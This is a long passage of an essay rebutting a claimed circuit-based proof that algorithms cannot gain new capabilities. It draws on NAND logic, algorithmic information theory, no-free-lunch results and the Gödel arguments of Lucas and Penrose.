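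Exclusive-or is one of many functions that can be built from NAND gates. A fifth gate, NAND(a, a), outputs x AND y, which is the digit to carry when adding x and y. Together, the five gates add two one-digit binary numbers. A circuit of nine NAND gates adds two digits and a carry from the column to the right, and a chain of sixty-four such circuits adds numbers up to about eighteen quintillion. Multiplication is repeated shifting and adding, and most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication and addition.

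People often call this emergence, because the whole has a capability that its parts lack. The capability isn't mysterious, though the word can suggest that, because the parts and their connections explain it completely. Anyone can follow the signals through the gates and see why the sum is correct.

### Combinations of existing capabilities

Mappouras and Rossides could reply that the circuit is no counterexample, because exclusive-or is a combination of four NANDs and so was never a new capability in the relevant sense. Their abstract allows that AI models can show "combinations and permutations of existing functional capabilities".

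The answer saves the proof only by changing what it proves. Step 6 is false if combinations can count as new, as exclusive-or shows. If they never count as new, the theorem is true, but steps 4 to 7 and their argument about smallest circuits are unnecessary. Every computable function, on inputs of any fixed size, is a combination of NAND gates, so by this definition no computable function is ever new, however it was obtained.

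A definition that strict also rules out the human inventions meant to illustrate creativity. Mappouras credits Euclid with general intelligence for inventing a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In its simplest form, the method is to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6), so the answer is 6. Before Euclid, people could already subtract numbers, compare them, and repeat an operation until some condition held. His method combines those three abilities, and a circuit can carry it out for numbers of any chosen size. If combinations of existing abilities never count as new functionality, Euclid's method doesn't either.

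The same applies to binary search, long division, double-entry bookkeeping and the procedure for using cribs against Enigma. It applies to any invention that someone can write down as a procedure, which includes most of what engineers and mathematicians have passed on.

A defender of the proof might reply that Euclid's method is a combination but his act of finding it was something more, which is probably closer to what most people mean by creativity. But finding the method was also a process, which began with what Euclid knew and noticed and ended with the method. If a program could carry out that process, it too would be a combination of NAND gates and would count as uncreative under the theorem. If no program could, that would be a major discovery about human thought. The circuit argument doesn't establish which is true, because it deals only with circuits, so anyone who assumes that Euclid's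 thinking was not a computation is assuming the conclusion.

Step 6 is also false if only *some* combinations count as new, such as those that nobody in the field knew before, as the abstract's phrase "new and previously unknown" might suggest. This is a sensible way to talk about novelty, but a whole can be unknown to a field even when all of its parts are known. A sonnet that nobody has written before consists of words that everybody knows, and its novelty doesn't come from the first thirteen lines or from the last one.

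A program can also find a combination that nobody gave it, as in the search for an adding table. That example wouldn't impress anyone, because adding one is so simple. How impressive a combination is depends on how hard it was to find and how useful it is, which are matters of degree and play no part in the proof.

Mappouras's own examples don't fit the strict definition either. In the Mind Matters podcast episode *Beyond Imitation*, he discusses why image generators struggle to draw a clock showing 6:30 or a hexagonal stop sign, and argues that they lack a real understanding of the mechanics behind the information they process. A hexagonal stop sign clearly combines two familiar things. If drawing one correctly would be evidence of new functional information, then combinations count as new. If it would not, it is hard to see how failing to draw one is evidence about creativity. Such failures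 are also no evidence about algorithms in general, because a few lines of code can draw six equal sides around the word "stop", or put an hour hand at 195 degrees and a minute hand at 180.

### Memory that changes during a run

The circuits discussed so far have no memory. Such a circuit always computes the same function, so in a trivial sense it never gains functionality, and showing this doesn't require a proof by smallest counterexample. In the terms of *Turing Test 2.0*, it is always in the static state. Mappouras defines general intelligence by a change in what the system can do, so the relevant circuits are those that can be changed.

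NAND gates can provide memory as well. Take two gates and connect each one's output to an input of the other:

- p = NAND(s, q)
- q = NAND(r, p)

Both s and r start at 1. If s drops to 0 for a moment, p becomes 1, which makes q become 0. When s returns to 1, p stays at 1 because q is still 0. If r drops to 0 for a moment instead, q becomes 1 and p becomes 0, and they stay that way after r returns to 1. When s and r are both 1 again, the circuit's state depends on which of them dropped last, so the circuit stores one bit.

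A single NAND gate can't store a bit. Without feedback, its output depends only on its present inputs. If we connect its output to one of its inputs and hold the other input at 1, the gate keeps inverting its own output and never settles. The smallest NAND circuit that stores a bit therefore has two gates, and neither can store anything once they are separated. This is a second counterexample to step 6, and a more damaging one, because memory lets a machine do something tomorrow that it could not do today.

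If the stored bit p is connected to one input of the exclusive-or circuit and a signal x to the other, the output is the same as x when p is 0 and the opposite of x when p is 1. Changing p from 0 to 1 therefore turns the circuit from a repeater into an inverter without altering its gates. With four stored bits and gates to select among them, a circuit can compute any of the sixteen functions of two inputs, depending on the values of the bits. The billions of learned parameters in a neural network play the same role.

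A fairly good reply to this is that a machine with memory can be "unrolled" into one large circuit without memory. Each step gets a fresh copy of the machine's gates, and each copy passes its stored bits to the next. The large circuit computes a fixed function from the memory's starting contents and all the outside input the machine ever receives to everything the machine ever does. Seen this way, the original circuit and its inputs determine the machine's whole history, and nothing is added along the way.

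But on this accounting, the machine could already do on the first day whatever it would be able to do after a thousand days of experience. That isn't how we normally talk about capabilities. If we say that a child can't read yet, we don't take it back on the grounds that she would be able to read after a few years of school. Mappouras doesn't talk that way either, since his training state adds t to what the student can already do. Unrolling shows that a deterministic machine's behaviour follows from its starting point and its inputs. The theorem is about gaining capabilities, and for that we have to compare the machine at two different times. (How much of such a gain comes from the inputs is the subject of the formal models of learning.)

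### What counts as present in a universal machine

The theorem is about capabilities "not already present in the initial algorithm itself", a phrase that is as hard to apply to a computer processor as it was to the four-line interpreter. The programs that people will write for the processor ten years from now are already reachable in it, because some input makes it run each of them, but they are not explicit in its gates.

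When a person writes a program, it seems right to say that the program comes from outside, so the processor was taught. It is less clear what to say when the processor itself found the program by search.

Counting gates doesn't help locate the capability either. One can translate each program into a dedicated circuit, as in step 2, and ask whether that circuit is creative. But a machine that rewrites its own program corresponds to a series of circuits, one for each version. The proof is about whether a single circuit exceeds itself, and it doesn't compare the first circuit in such a series with the last.

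Even for one gate, which functionality is present depends partly on how one reads the device. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* describes a physical operation that takes two bits, x and y, and returns two, NAND(x, y) and y. Someone who reads the first output bit finds a NAND gate, but the second bit is only a copy of y. The paper concludes that it is more accurate to say such an operation can contain or implement a NAND gate than to say it is one.

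One could try to make "present" exact by listing the functions a system can compute. But an old result shows that an algorithm can produce a computable function missing from an explicit list, even an infinite one. Suppose a program lists computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which gives a whole number for every whole-number input. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function differs from f₁ on the input 1, from f₂ on the input 2, and so on, so it is not on the list, yet anyone who has the listing program can compute it. *Informal Concepts in Machines* (Ammon, 2010) claims a constructive proof of this kind of result, and calls machines that can produce functions outside any given list of this sort "creative". The term is generous, since the construction is mechanical and g can itself go on a longer list. Still, to deny that g is new, we have to say that it was implicit in the original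 list, which is the same reasoning as saying that exclusive-or was implicit in NAND.

### The inference about human minds

The abstract says that the proof has implications for "the origins of human intelligence" but doesn't spell them out. It points towards the argument that human intelligence is not an algorithm, because no algorithm can create new functional capabilities and people can, as the growth of science and technology shows.

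The argument is valid if "new" means the same thing in both premises, but a single meaning that makes both believable is hard to find. The first premise holds if combinations never count as new. The second is obvious if they do count, since people have combined existing abilities into new ones throughout history. Under the stricter meaning, the second premise needs evidence that people have created something that is *not* a combination of simple computable steps, and the steam engine, calculus and the deciphering of Enigma don't provide it.

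Proofs of famous theorems are also not evidence that humans can reach results no algorithm can. Mind Matters cites Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's solution of the Poincaré Conjecture as milestones of human creativity. Mathematicians can in principle write out such a proof in a formal language, where each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program that lists every possible text in order of length and checks each one will eventually find it. This would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, so it doesn't explain how Wiles found his proof, but it does mean that an algorithm can reach the same result. Wiles differs from the program in how quickly he got there, and the circuit proof does not cover speed.

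In September 2025, three months before the proof, Mind Matters also listed a solution to the Collatz Conjecture, another open problem, among the breakthroughs that would be strong evidence of general intelligence in a machine. If the proof is right, no machine can ever make such a breakthrough, and a machine's solution to the conjecture would have to count as a combination of existing capabilities. It would then be hard to explain why Wiles's proof was more than such a combination.

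What would really support the second premise in its strict sense is an incomputable function that people can reliably compute. No undisputed example exists. (Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is the best-known attempt to show that human understanding goes beyond computation.)

The physical Church–Turing thesis points to the opposite conclusion, since a brain is a physical system. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) presents this argument using Deutsch's version of the thesis, then rejects it. Deutsch found that an ordinary Turing machine couldn't satisfy his strict version for quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. Quantum computation would not make a brain creative by the standard of the 2025 proof, because a quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine, though probably some of them much faster.

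*Why machines will still not rule the world* argues against the conclusion because nobody can mathematically model the total behaviour of a complex system such as human cognition, and a process nobody can model is not computable. The first claim may remain true for a long time. The second is wrong, because a function is computable if a program for it exists, even if nobody can identify that program. One example is the function that ignores its input and returns 1 if the Collatz Conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. It is computable because it either always returns 1 or always returns 0, and a trivial program can do either. We just don't know which program is the right one. In the same way, a brain could be computable even if nobody ever found the program.

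None of this proves that a Turing machine can simulate a brain. Gandy's result covers discrete, deterministic machines, and a brain may be neither. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) notes that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and that some versions could be true while others are false. Whether brains are computable is therefore partly an empirical question about physics, and we can't answer it with an argument about NAND gates.

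Randomness doesn't give a brain a function that no algorithm could compute. The nervous system is noisy, and an infinite sequence of truly random coin tosses is almost certain to be incomputable. But *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) warns against confusing a system that has uncomputable aspects, such as random ones, with a system that can compute more than a Turing machine. A capability has to be reliable. If a process that tosses at most a hundred coins gives the right answer at least two times out of three for every input, a program without coins can try every possible sequence of tosses and return the answer that most of them lead to. Noise may still help a brain to explore, but a computer can be given a source of noise too.

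According to the same paper, humans can follow any instructions they can memorise on any data they can memorise, so they match a universal machine until they run out of memory, "which is usually pretty quickly". This doesn't settle whether humans can also invent instructions. But they can do everything in the proof's first three steps by hand, and this isn't usually taken as a sign that they are uncreative.

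The word "origins" in the abstract raises a further problem, because the standard account of how human intelligence arose is evolution. Organisms vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. Programs can imitate each of these steps, which mostly rearrange and modify what is already there. If combinations never count as new, then the eye is not a new capability, since it is an arrangement of molecules that cannot see on their own. If the eye does count as new, then blind variation and selection created a capability that none of its ingredients had, and they could have produced a creative brain in the same way.

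## What information theory says about how much a program can add

The circuit proof doesn't measure how much a circuit contains, so it can't compare a whole with its parts. Information theory has such measures, and mathematicians have used them to prove several theorems that sound much like the claim that an algorithm can output only what someone put into it. These theorems are correct, but each one limits a particular quantity, and a system can gain a capability without increasing that quantity.

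### The shortest program that prints a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most 1% of the strings of any given length have a description more than seven bits shorter than themselves (Shen, 2015, *Around Kolmogorov complexity*). The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, because adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another.

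Now let f be any computable function, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program for it. The following construction limits the complexity of f(x):

1. Take the shortest program that prints x. It has K(x) bits.
2. Take the shortest program that computes f. It has K(f) bits.
3. Put a fixed routine in front that runs the first program and passes its output to the second. This costs c bits, whatever x and f are.
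4. The result is a program that prints f(x). The shortest such program can't be longer, so K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a constant c. This constant is the length of a routine that runs the shortest programs for printing the original program and its input, then runs the original program on that input. (Each of these shortest programs has to mark its own end, so that the routine knows where the next one begins.) Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call this property information non-increase in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If c is small, a 1,000-bit program with a 1,000-bit input can't print a string whose complexity is 10,000 bits, no matter how long it runs.

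This is a real limit, but specifying a capability can take very few bits. For example, the search through 5,832 tables found one for adding, and identifying any one of those tables by number takes at most 13 bits. Once a program contains the rules for building the candidates, it therefore needs at most 13 more bits to be able to add, and the four test cases already supplied them.

The inequality also doesn't rule out Mappouras's generating state. Under his first rule, the new functional information is already part of the system's non-functional information, so the system's total information doesn't have to grow. For example, the key that the cipher program finds is one of 26! possibilities, so it contains about 88 bits of information, but the encrypted message and the statistics of English already determine the key.

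### Information about a particular thing

Complexity alone is an odd measure of what a program has added, because a program with access to coin tosses can increase it just by outputting noise, which nobody would call an invention. The more relevant theorems concern information *about* something.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the result, out of the one bit needed to know it for certain. The data processing inequality implies that no analysis of the report can increase that amount. In symbols, if Y depends on W only through X, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W). Here W is the result of the toss, X is the report, Y is the output of the analysis, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. New evidence,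 such as a second witness's report or a look at the coin, could increase the amount. Similarly, a fixed set of data limits what a learning program can find out about the world, but does not determine how much of that information the program can already use.

Shannon's mutual information describes averages over many cases. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin 2026, first published in 1984) proves a counterpart for individual strings. It defines the information that x and y share as I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Deterministic processing of x can't raise this by more than a small constant. Random processing can do so by luck, but the chance of gaining k bits is at most about 1 in 2ᵏ.

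A program that makes one guess at a 20-bit password has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With the pass-or-fail feedback that Mappouras's third rule allows, it could keep guessing and would eventually find the password. But that feedback is information from outside the program, so a system can pass his test without creating any information in Levin's sense.

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin goes further and suggests that no physically realizable process can increase information about a specific mathematical sequence. His 1984 paper illustrates the idea with the library of all mathematical publications and the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than ten billion symbols. He predicts that the two share no more information than it takes to say which library and which set we mean. The library is full of true statements, but they add little shared information because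 most follow from axioms that take few bits to write down.

Levin presents this as a postulate rather than a theorem, an extended form of the Church–Turing thesis. If he is right, it limits mathematicians as much as machines, so it would not support the idea that people can add something algorithms cannot.

### Can a theorem outweigh its axioms?

Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the early 1970s, applies to formal theories, such as the axioms of arithmetic together with rules of proof. If all of a theory's theorems are true, there is a number c such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than c.

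The proof is by contradiction. If the theory could prove such statements for arbitrarily large k, a program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one showing that some string x has K(x) > k, and then print x. This program needs to contain only the theory, the search routine and the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits. For large k, the whole program is much shorter than k bits, which contradicts K(x) > k because K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

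Shen estimates that c is below 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the complexity of the string is almost certainly greater than 100,000, but neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

Chaitin drew from this the broader lesson that a set of axioms can't yield theorems containing more information than the axioms do. As he put it, you can't derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. Mappouras and Rossides make a close variant of this claim, in which the program replaces the axioms and its capabilities replace the theorems.

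The moral is false, as Salehi (2023) explains in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*. Don Fallis pointed out in 1996 that a sound theory proves infinitely many theorems, while only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given limit. Nearly all the theorems are therefore more complex than the axioms. For instance, arithmetic proves n = n for every number n, including a million-digit number picked at random. That theorem is uninteresting, but it has a complexity of over three million bits.

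In 1992 Chaitin retreated to the claim that axioms can't yield a theorem which *asserts* that a specific object is much more complex than the axioms are. Salehi observes that this only restates the incompleteness theorem. The claim doesn't conflict with the Kolmogorov inequality, because a program that prints only that one theorem needs n as input, whereas a program that prints all the theorems needs no input.

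### A million digits of π

Each decimal digit takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so writing out a million digits of π takes about 3.3 million bits. But a program of a few hundred characters can calculate as many digits as we like. To get exactly a million, we only have to include the number 1,000,000 in the program, which takes 20 bits.

| Digits of π | Bits to write them out | Bits to state how many |
|---|---|---|
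| 1,000 | 3,300 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.3 billion | 30 |

The program adds almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure. Its text does not state the billionth digit of π, but a description of the program also describes that digit, because running the program produces it.

The same reasoning applies to any closed program, one that receives no input after it starts. Anyone who knows the program, its starting state and the number of steps it has taken can work out everything it has produced so far. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) gives the limit as K(state at time t) ≤ K(system) + K(starting state) + K(t) + c. Only K(t) changes, and it grows roughly like the logarithm of t. At a billion steps a second, a program needs about 32 years to take 10¹⁸ steps.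 Writing that number takes 60 bits, so over those 32 years the complexity can rise by only about 60 bits.

The complexity of a program's output has no ceiling, though. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print numbers more complex than any limit we choose, but it needs about 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach a typical million-bit number. A program that reads a file of a million random bits can reach the same complexity at once, so the logarithmic limit comes more from the lack of outside input than from the program being an algorithm.

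### Why low complexity can be useful

A closed program can still produce something worth having. Shen treats a formal theory as a program that runs forever and prints theorems. For arithmetic, the program could simply search through all possible proofs. Such a program is short, so its endless output has very low complexity, but that output includes every theorem that anyone will ever derive from the axioms. A page of coin tosses longer than the program has higher complexity than the entire list of theorems. *Organized Complexity* (2016) calls it an error to believe that Kolmogorov complexity measures the value of information.

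The list of theorems is nearly useless in practice because the interesting ones are buried among trivial ones like 7 = 7, and reaching them would take far too long. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this because it doesn't include running time.

In 1988 the physicist Charles H. Bennett proposed a measure that does take account of it. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time a universal machine needs to produce it from its shortest program. A million zeros are shallow because the loop runs quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program simply contains them and copies them out. In the abstract that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints, Bennett lists the human body and the digits of π as objects with "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history". (The digits of π are a fairly mild example, since a modern computer calculates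 a million of them in about a second.)

*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives a cellular automaton as another example. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly updates according to its own value and its neighbours'. The rule and the starting row are easy to describe, so the successive values of the central cell have almost no complexity. But computing N of those values takes a number of operations proportional to N², and presumably no other method is much faster.

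Depth also obeys a conservation law, which Bennett called the slow-growth law. No deterministic process can quickly turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a random process is unlikely to, but a slow process can. A closed program can therefore add the results of a large amount of work, which nobody else then has to repeat. A table of logarithms was useful for the same reason, even though everything in it followed from the definition of a logarithm.

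A deep string can also be useless. For example, a program that scrambles a number for a year and prints every billionth result presumably produces a deep string that has no use. No algorithm can calculate logical depth, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) notes, and the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard measures fail to describe modern machine learning because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, a program's description is equivalent to the result of running it for a year, but for anyone else the two are very different. One of their motivating examples is a program that starts with only the rules of a game and becomes superhuman at it through self-play.

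Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures how much structure an observer can extract from data within a time limit T. Imagine sending someone the data in two parts. The first is a model, P, that predicts the data and runs within the time limit. The second is whatever the model fails to predict, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits for data X. A larger model costs more to send but may leave less to correct. Let P* be the model that makes the average total as small as possible:

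- Epiplexity is the length of P*, in bits.
- Time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed for the part P* can't predict.

For coin tosses, the best model is very short and predicts nothing, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is large. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long one that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, a deterministic program can greatly increase the information a limited observer sees, but all of the increase looks like noise to that observer.

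Finzi and colleagues used three cellular automata to test whether a closed program can also create structure for an observer to learn. Each automaton follows one of 256 rules, so specifying the rule takes only eight bits. They ran each rule for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, there was little to learn, and the models soon predicted the final row almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the result looked like pure noise. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs were almost the same length and ran for the same time, but they produced very different amounts of learnable structure.

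Another of their experiments bears more directly on functionality absent from a specification. A short program randomly chose the probabilities of each of eight symbols following another, and used them to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. It then deleted the probabilities for some of the symbols, and the models received the rest along with the sequence. To predict well, a model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. The generating program never did this, since it had the full table. The trained models learned to do it, and their error fell to the theoretical minimum for a system that both reads the given probabilities and estimates the missing ones.

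So a model can acquire a procedure that is not in the program that made its data. This doesn't violate the Kolmogorov inequality, because the generating program, the training algorithm and the random numbers together determine the model. In the terms used earlier, the procedure was derivable from the three together but not explicit in the generating program.

The structure can also depend on the limits of the observer's computing power. When Finzi and colleagues gave models enough computing power to work through rule 54 step by step, the estimated epiplexity abruptly fell. These models could apply the short rule repeatedly, while models with less computing power had needed a catalogue of recurring patterns and what happens when they collide. Part of what we call discovery may also depend on such limits. For example, an observer who could simulate every molecule in a storm might not need the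 concept of a weather front.

Epiplexity has serious limitations as evidence. The definition refers to the best possible model, which nobody can find, so the reported values are estimates from neural networks. The theory also establishes much less than the experiments suggest. Assuming that secure one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which they acknowledge is very modest. They think it likely, but haven't proved, that a program's length sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity of its output. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures is useful for any particular task.

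### No free lunch and the cost of a good search

A program can find capabilities by searching, so it matters how well it can search without prior knowledge of its target. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for optimization, which show that all search methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

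An example with four boxes shows why. One box holds a prize, which is equally likely to be in any of them, and the others are empty. Any order of opening them finds the prize after 2.5 boxes on average. Suppose instead that each of the other boxes contains a note giving its distance from the prize. If we open the first box and find a note reading 3, the prize is in the fourth. Starting with the first box then takes one box if the prize is there and two otherwise, an average of 1.75. But if someone might have shuffled the contents of the boxes, with every arrangement equally likely, the notes don't help and the average returns to 2.5.

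Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally well on a set of equally likely problems if, and only if, every shuffled version of a problem in the set is also in the set. Very few sets satisfy this condition, and Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to. *Social Algorithms* (2018) mentions another exception, which Wolpert and Macready themselves found in 2005. Some methods can do better than others in co-evolution, where the candidates develop in response to one another.

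William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and Robert J. Marks, who interviewed Mappouras for Mind Matters, turned this line of thought into a claim about conservation in two 2009 papers. If a blind guess succeeds with probability p and a search succeeds with probability q, they say the search has log₂(q/p) bits of *active information*. A single guess at the cipher key has one chance in 26! of being right, and the cipher program nearly always succeeds, so the program has about 88 bits. Their conservation principle is that finding such a search requires at least as much information as the search provides.

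*The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that at most one in 2ᵇ of all possible search strategies has an advantage of b bits or more. The average chance of success over all strategies is p. An advantage of b bits means succeeding with probability 2ᵇ × p, so if more than one in 2ᵇ strategies did at least that well, the average would be above p.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics and object to what people infer from it. The count treats all strategies as equally likely, but people don't choose strategies at random. The mathematician Olle Häggström made this objection in a 2007 paper, *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*. The cipher program looks at pairs of letters because English has stable letter frequencies and because a nearly correct key produces nearly correct text. The letter frequencies are a fact about the world that someone can learn by counting letters in a newspaper.

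Dembski had earlier used a different "law of conservation of information" to argue that highly ordered structures can't emerge by chance. *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design* (2009) concludes that the argument is invalid and the law unnecessary.

A search must still fit its problem somehow to beat chance. But the fit doesn't have to come from a mind, and the same fit can produce many successes. The table of letter pairs has a fixed size, yet the program can use it on any number of English messages, extracting another 88-bit key from each.

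### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (*Artificial Life*, 2018) studied whether a closed program that runs forever can keep producing things that are ever more complex and not just noise, treating this as a problem about evolution. They define open-ended evolution as a process in which, at any time, some later state is more complex than the present one. A program that merely counts satisfies this definition, so they also define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps growing without falling back significantly and random strings don't count as complex. One measure that excludes random strings in this way is sophistication. It divides a near-shortest description of a string into a program that captures the string's structure and a remainder with no pattern, then counts only the program.

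In their model, a system has adapted when a short program can recover a description of the environment from the system's state. They prove that if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when the adaptations occur, or even list infinitely many of the times. In outline, the proof supposes that an algorithm could compute the time of the *i*th adaptation. That algorithm, the system and the number *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*th adapted state. The algorithm and the system never change, and most numbers *i* have no pattern. For infinitely many adapted states, nearly all the structure would therefore be in the algorithm and the system, so the states' sophistication could hardly grow.

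A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Such a question can be about a computable system, so calling a behavior undecidable doesn't mean that no algorithm can behave that way. The universal machine's interpreter has four mechanical lines, and anyone can work out its next step. Yet Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every table and tape, whether it will ever stop. In one of their proofs, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a similar system that displays one string until a chosen program halts and a different string from then on. We can compute what it displays at any step by running it that far, but no general method can determine whether the switch will ever come.

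Even the counting program has undecidable features. It reaches every number, including numbers of every level of sophistication, but no algorithm can pick out an infinite series of them whose sophistication steadily rises.

This theorem comes closer than the others to supporting an incomputable kind of creativity. If a closed program prints inventions forever, infinitely many of them must have low sophistication that grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of their place in the list. If AGI had to sustain strong open-ended evolution without outside input, no algorithm could be an AGI.

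But nobody has shown that people meet this very demanding definition. Human inventors get constant input from the world. They have also made only finitely many inventions, and the theorem allows a program to make any finite number of sophisticated ones. The only example of strong open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give is incomputable, since running it would require solving the halting problem.

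The result also depends on the measure of complexity. They conjecture that it holds for every adequate measure, but acknowledge that Bennett's algorithm for generating deep strings contradicts the conjecture if ordinary logical depth counts as adequate.

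## Other arguments that general intelligence cannot be computed

Theorems about information limit what a closed program can produce, but neither they nor the circuit proof identify anything that people can do and programs can't. Other authors have tried to identify such an ability, or have argued that AGI is out of reach for a different reason. They disagree about what is impossible. Some describe a truth or a function that a given machine can never reach. Others start from the fact that no program can behave perfectly, or argue that nobody could list or model everything an intelligent system would have to deal with. Another argument is that learning human behaviour from examples would take too long, even if a suitable program exists.

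### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a formula meaning roughly "this formula has no proof in the system". If the formula had a proof, the system could also prove that this proof exists, which is the formula's denial. A consistent system can't prove both, so the formula has no proof and is therefore true.

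The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and initial assumptions, so we can write them down as rules and axioms.
2. Everything the machine asserts about arithmetic is then a theorem of that formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent, there is a Gödel formula that it can't assert.
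4. We can see that this formula is true.
5. So we are not that machine, and the same steps work against any other machine.

Adding the formula to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel formula. A routine that adds such formulas forever doesn't help either, because the routine follows a finite rule and the resulting system still has a Gödel formula of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one machine and stick to it. He claims only that minds differ from machines in this respect, not that they are better overall.

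The problem is in step 4, because Gödel's theorem shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent. The usual formal systems for arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. A person has an advantage over the machine only if the person also knows that the machine is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust the standard axioms of arithmetic, but nobody has comparable reasons to trust a formal system complicated enough to describe a whole human mind.

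Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that constructing the formula requires understanding the program in detail, and we might be machines whose program is too complex for us to understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might well help him construct the formula, but he would still need to know that the program was consistent.

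Lucas thinks that we can reasonably assert our own consistency. People do contradict themselves, but he calls these contradictions mistakes rather than set policies, because we withdraw them when we notice. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, while people won't assert just anything. This seems a fair description of people, but a program can also make errors and correct them.

Lucas considers a program, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop any that led to a contradiction. He answers that Gödel's method still applies as long as the program follows definite rules, but that isn't true in general. Suppose a program goes through all other programs, asserting that each will never stop, while running them in parallel. It withdraws the assertion about any program that stops. Its final verdict on every program is correct.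 But no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never stop, so no formal system has exactly those final verdicts as its theorems, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. However, nobody can ever be sure, just from watching, that a particular verdict is final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied such trial-and-error procedures in 1965.

The limit therefore applies to reasoners that never retract a conclusion. Turing had already said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. Lucas's argument works only if people are infallible in the relevant judgments and still surpass every machine, which nobody has shown.

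People have similar blind spots. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make everyone else's mind superior to his.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's theorem about programs that never stop. He presented a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths, so F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must be sound too. I can therefore see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, although it should capture everything I can work out under this assumption. The contradiction is meant to show that no formal system captures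 my reasoning.

This version requires me to know that I am sound, though it doesn't require an outsider to inspect the machine. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this requirement its greatest vulnerability, and he argued that believing in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction anyway. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a flawed proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody refuted it until 1890.

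Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that he was concerned only with what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. If a proof counts as unassailable only when no one will ever find a mistake in it, then mathematicians are sound by definition, but they can't tell which of their proofs qualify.

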